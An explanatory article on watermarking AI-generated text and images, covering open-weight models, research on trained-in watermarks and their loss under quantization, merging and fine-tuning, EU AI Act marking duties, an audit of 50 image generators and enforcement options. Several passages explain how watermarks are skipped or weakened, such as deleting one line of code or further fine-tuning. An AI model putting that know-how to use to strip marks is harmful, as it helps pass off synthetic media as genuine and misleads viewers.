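A camera can sign its photographs without AI companies' cooperation, but AI output has a watermark only if somebody adds one. A commercial provider adds it on its own servers, where customers can't interfere. An open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, so the user chooses what other software runs with it, including any that adds a watermark.

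### A step that anyone can skip

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was one of the first good image generators that anyone could download. Its published code generated a picture and then called a separate function to add an invisible watermark. Users could turn off the watermark by deleting one line of code.

Text watermarks are just as easy to skip, because the model only supplies word probabilities and separate software picks the marked words. Anyone with the weights can read the probabilities directly and pick words with an ordinary random number generator, as *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) points out.

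Signed metadata is also hard to secure on a home computer. The program that signs pictures needs a secret key, and a user who extracts that key can sign anything. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep their signing keys confidential unless that isn't possible, for example when the system runs locally.

### Building the watermark into the weights

To mark text from an open-weight model, a developer has to change the model itself so that its probabilities carry the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several ways of doing this.

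One approach is to train the model to produce the watermark itself. The developer runs one copy of the model with ordinary watermarking software, which favours certain words depending on the word before. The developer then trains a second copy until its word probabilities match those of the first. The second copy writes marked text without extra software, and the usual detector still works.

Another method, GaussMark, adds small secret random numbers to some of the model's weights. The detector checks whether moving the weights further in the same secret direction would make the text more likely. Detection takes more computation than counting favoured words because the detector has to run the model.

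Both methods work well if nobody touches the model afterwards, but people often do. By early 2025 Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, hosted almost 200,000 edited models. Three kinds of change are especially common:

- Quantization stores the weights less precisely, so that the model fits on a smaller computer.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new material, such as maths problems or German text.
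- Merging blends the weights of two or more models to combine their skills.

Gloaguen and colleagues put watermarks into Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and made each of these changes to it. They then generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version and set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the model | Texts detected, trained-in watermark | Texts detected, GaussMark |
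|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 98% to 99% | 95% to 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merged, nine-tenths unmarked original | 4% | 10% |
| Fully fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fully fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

A detection rate of 4% is no better than chance, since the detector flags 5% of unmarked texts. Merging with the original model dilutes the watermark, and fine-tuning on unmarked text trains the model to write without it. With only 100 texts per version, the middle figures could be off by about ten points, but the overall pattern is clear.

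How much fine-tuning weakens a trained-in watermark depends heavily on the method. Fine-tuning on maths with a lighter method, which leaves most of the weights unchanged, barely affected the watermark, and the detector still caught 99% of general texts. Full fine-tuning on the same material cut that to 55%.

People can make any of these changes without intending to remove the watermark. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may destroy the watermark without knowing it was there.

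### Newer watermarks for open models

Longer watermark training helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, a small older model, Gloaguen and colleagues trained the watermark in with about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million. When they put it in from the start of training and later fine-tuned the model on maths, the detector caught 91% of texts, compared with 48% for the shorter method. After fine-tuning on general web text, the detector caught only 57%, and training a large modern model this way would be expensive.

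*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that its watermark better survives merging. Each training step blends the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, measures how far the blend is from producing marked text, and adjusts the model to reduce that gap. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this training took about six hours on eight graphics processors, which any serious developer can afford.

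Fine-tuning is still the main cause of watermark weakening in open-weight models. In tests by Scharff and colleagues, the detector caught about 98% of texts before fine-tuning. Afterwards it caught 15% to 25% of texts on the subject of the fine-tuning material and 28% to 40% of texts on other subjects. *OpenStamp* (2026) presents another watermark that withstood fine-tuning better than three earlier ones, but all four weakened as training continued.

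So a deliberate attacker can probably weaken any of these marks with a modest amount of extra training. The marks are more useful for identifying text from people who aren't trying to remove them. Many people run quantized models at home because the full version is too big, and quantization leaves the watermark almost intact. If developers built marks into the weights, text from these users, which is usually unmarked now, would be marked by default.

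These tests cover text. There is less to report on images, although Meta has worked with other researchers on a watermark that is added during image generation and might suit open models.

A mark in the weights also can't show that a company approved what the model wrote. Anyone with the model can make it produce marked text on any subject, including abuse that the company's own service would refuse to write.

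### Who has to mark under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, someone who releases a complete AI system under an open-source licence has to mark its output like any other provider, even though the Act often treats open-source developers more lightly. But the duty applies to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. Paragraph 24 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirms that developers who publish open-source models or other components don't have to mark output unless what they publish is itself a system.

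| Who | Duty to mark AI output |
|---|---|
| A developer that publishes only a model's weights | No, but the Commission encourages it |
| A developer that publishes a complete open-source image generator | Yes |
| A company that builds a service on a downloaded model | Yes, even if the model has no watermark |
| A company that retrains another provider's system and offers it under its own name | Yes, for the new system |
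| A person who uses an image app for fun | No, but the app's provider has to mark |
| A website that hosts other people's AI pictures | No, but the Commission encourages it to keep the marks |

Companies outside the EU are covered if they offer their system there. They are also covered if people in the EU use its output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable.

A company that builds on another developer's model can rely on that developer's watermark, but it remains responsible if the watermark fails. Given the results for fine-tuning, a company that adapts a model would be unwise to assume the watermark is still there. If the model makes images, the company can simply add a watermark to each finished one.

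One reasonable argument for leaving out model developers is that a duty to build in a mark that ordinary fine-tuning removes would impose costs without reliably marking what people eventually see. An early draft of the Code went further and suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Law firms and compliance officers who advise small app companies would probably have welcomed that, because a few large developers would have done the technical work for thousands of small ones.

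The exclusion isn't quite complete. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission says model-level marking may be part of how they do it.

### Running a model at home

The AI Act places duties on deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but it exempts people whose use is purely personal and non-professional. The Commission's examples include a student who uses AI for homework and a person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media. The Act does not require either of them to label the result, though other laws may still apply. Anyone who regularly earns money from such uses counts as a professional and loses the exemption.

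The provider is responsible for adding the machine-readable mark, so an ordinary app's output should carry it whoever uses the app. The provider is harder to identify when someone downloads a model from one developer and runs it with a free program from another. Each developer can argue that what it published isn't an AI system on its own.

That leaves the user, who might also count as a provider. The Commission treats an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as one, and a strict court might treat a hobbyist the same way. But no authority is likely to inspect home computers for missing watermarks, so in practice nobody has to mark these pictures. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

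### An audit of 50 image generators

In *Missing the Mark*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2026) checked how many widely used image generators marked their pictures before the EU duty applied. They made at least two pictures with each of 50 systems, including one of a PhD student and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata and ran the publicly available watermark detectors.

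They found some machine-readable mark in 19 systems, or 38%. The full results, in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, show large differences between types of provider:

| Type of system | Tested | With a mark in at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that use another company's model and say so | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
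| Apps that offer a model under their own brand without naming it | 15 | 3 |

The 38% is generous. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their pictures. Six relied entirely on metadata that is easily lost and lacks C2PA's signature. Only three had an invisible watermark in every picture tested. However, the researchers may have missed some watermarks because they could look only for those with a public detector.

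Whether a Stable Diffusion image carries a watermark depends on the service that generates it. DreamStudio, the image service run by the model's developer, Stability AI, added one. The researchers also tested three versions of Stable Diffusion through the simple image tool on Hugging Face's model pages, and found no watermark in any of the pictures. Watermarking was a separate step that whoever set up the tool had apparently left out, though not to deceive anyone.

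Nobody seems to have repeated this audit since the duty began in August 2026. The closest work is Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which reports 243 tests on products from 13 companies. But Indicator tested the companies' detectors, and it chose companies with at least a million monthly users, which left out most of the small apps that did worst in the earlier audit.

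Volunteers would have to repeat the 2025 audit, because EU law doesn't require anyone to. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Article 50 requires neither a shared test of the marks nor an independent audit, and warns that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual". Many of the systems in the 2025 audit had until December 2 to comply, so even a careful test in the autumn would have shown more about which providers adopted marking early than about which ones broke the law.

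### Companies missing from the Code

Black Forest Labs, Meta and Mistral all publish open-weight models and have signed the Code's section for providers. Amazon, xAI and Midjourney were not on the European Commission's list of signatories on November 18, 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, were also absent.

Not signing is poor evidence that a company doesn't mark its output. Adobe isn't on the list either, yet it helps run C2PA, and the 2025 audit found signed metadata in images from its generator, Firefly. The audit also found metadata in images from xAI and Midjourney, although it wasn't the signed C2PA kind.

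Neither the 2025 audit nor Indicator's test covered Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, so there is less evidence about them. DeepSeek introduced AI labels in China when the law there required them, but that law doesn't require a watermark in text, so DeepSeek's compliance is little evidence of what its users in Europe get.

A signature from the Chinese developers would settle only part of the question, because European companies that build services on their weights have to do the marking themselves.

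Model developers can volunteer to apply the Code to their models as well as their services, but the list of signatories gives only names. It doesn't show whether Meta or Mistral made that choice, or whether the weights that Mistral publishes contain a mark.

### How much a missing mark tells a viewer

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much these gaps matter. In a set of 1,000 pictures, half are AI-made. Providers that add marks produced 70% of the AI pictures, and 80% of those marks survive. Detectors find 99% of the surviving marks and never flag a genuine photograph.

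Providers then mark 350 pictures, 280 of the marks survive, and the detectors find 277 of them. The other 723 pictures have no detected mark, and 223 of those (31%) are AI-made.

| Situation | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
|---|---|
| No provider marks | 50% |
| 70% of AI pictures come from marking providers | 31% |
| The same, but every mark survives | 23% |
| Every provider marks, but 20% of marks are lost | 17% |

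With these numbers, getting the remaining providers to mark their output would achieve more than making existing watermarks indestructible. Most research goes into making watermarks more durable, partly because researchers can do that in a laboratory.

The calculation treats all AI pictures alike, but people who want to deceive are likely to choose their tools more carefully. If only 10% of deceptive pictures come from providers that mark, about 92% will show no mark, even if the deceivers make no special effort to remove marks.

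If 25 of the 1,000 pictures are deceptive, the detectors find 2 and miss 23. Deceptive pictures then make up 3.2% of the unmarked pictures, compared with 2.5% of all 1,000. An unmarked picture is less likely than the average picture to be AI-made, but slightly more likely to be deceptive.

The result depends on how often deceivers avoid marking providers. If they used them as often as everyone else, only 11 of their 25 pictures would go undetected, and the deceptive share of unmarked pictures would fall to 1.5%. A missing mark is a reason for slightly more suspicion only if fewer than about 35% of deceptive pictures come from marking providers. Nobody seems to have measured that share.

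### Is marking ordinary output still worthwhile?

One view is that unmarked models defeat the purpose of the EU's marking requirement, which is to reduce deception, because the people the EU worries about most can use them. Rijsbosch and colleagues expect it to be extremely difficult to protect society from malicious actors, because much of the technology is free to download and models are getting small enough to run at home. Deceivers also give up less quality by switching each year, as open models get closer to the best commercial ones. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" similarly argues that one unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone.

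The other view is that identifying AI pictures is still useful because most of them aren't deliberate fakes. Someone may make a picture of a flooded street as a joke, and a stranger may repost it as news. The person who made it had no reason to avoid the watermark, so a platform that checks for one can label the picture before it misleads anyone else. Watermarks can also help developers who want to keep AI output out of their training data, since missing a small amount does them little harm.

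Impulsive deceivers are somewhere in between. A teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate will probably use whatever app is already on the phone. If large providers mark their pictures, the school may be able to tell that it is synthetic. Those marks would not help identify pictures from a fraud ring that set up its own model months earlier.

The second view is more convincing, provided that people don't take a missing mark as evidence that a picture is genuine. The detectors in the example are useful because they correctly identify 277 AI pictures and flag no genuine ones. They do harm if a platform or a viewer treats the other 723 as genuine. A platform can reduce that risk by labeling pictures "made with AI" where it finds a mark and giving no assurance about the rest.

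### Acting on hosts

To reduce the number of unmarked pictures, regulators could start with the sites that distribute models, as California will from January 2027. Most people get open models from a few sites, so a rule for those sites could reach developers in many countries.

It is hard to decide what a host should require. If it requires only that watermarking code accompany the weights, users can skip that step. If it requires a mark in the weights themselves, it has to decide how to treat edited versions. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face alone. Many of these would fail a test for the watermark even if the original passed, though the people who uploaded them had done nothing dishonest. Banning them would do open-source developers a lot of harm, and anyone who wanted an unmarked model could still use a copy downloaded before the rule.

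A narrower rule, covering hosts that run models on their own servers, would make more sense. These hosts can watermark each picture before the user receives it, as Hugging Face could with the tools on its model pages. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the AI Act may already make Hugging Face responsible for these pictures. All five model pages they tested produced unmarked pictures, so adding watermarks there would be an easy improvement.

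### Acting on commercial services

Commercial apps are probably the best target for enforcement. They did badly in the 2025 audit, ordinary people use them, and the EU's marking duty already covers them. An inspector can download an app, make a picture and look for a mark in a few minutes, without knowing anything about the model behind it.

Many of these companies are hard for EU regulators to reach directly. In the audit, only three of the 40 providers outside Hugging Face were based in an EU country. But an app needs an app store and usually a payment service, and the companies that run those have offices in Europe. Removing an app from the store would hurt its provider more than a fine it might never pay.

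The model developers could also make compliance much easier. Nearly all the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two companies' models marked pictures by default, an app's pictures would carry the mark unless its maker deliberately removed it. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the EU could require this either by classifying the most advanced image models as posing systemic risks or by treating a company that sells ready-to-use access to a model as the provider of a system.

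Neither approach would affect someone who runs an older model at home. But persuading a dozen popular apps to add watermarks would probably mark far more pictures than pursuing thousands of hobbyists.

### Acting on harmful uses and unmarked fakes

Some harms don't depend on whether viewers know that a picture is synthetic. A watermark does little to help a woman whose colleague circulates a fake nude of her. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, along with systems that make child abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark.

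A ban like this applies whether or not the provider marks its output, and it barely burdens honest users. It works best for things that are always wrong, so it can't replace marking. A fake photograph of a politician may be satire on one site and fraud on another, and much political lying is legal. Anyone enforcing a ban on harmful use also has to find the person responsible, usually after the damage is done.

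Forensic software tries to detect unmarked fakes by looking for traces that image generators leave by accident, so it doesn't need the provider's help. The Code makes this kind of detection optional, and Verfassungsblog argues that the Code dismisses the method too early.

The example of 1,000 pictures supports that argument. Suppose a platform runs forensic software on the 723 pictures without a detected mark, and the software catches 80% of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It will find 178 more AI pictures and wrongly flag 5 genuine ones. About 8% of the remaining pictures will be AI-made, which is lower than the 17% that universal marking alone would leave.

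Real software may well do worse, especially on pictures from a new model, and deceivers can test their fakes against it before posting them. The 5 photographs also matter because their owners have done nothing wrong and may be unable to prove it. Forensic results are therefore better used to choose which pictures a person should examine than to label pictures automatically.
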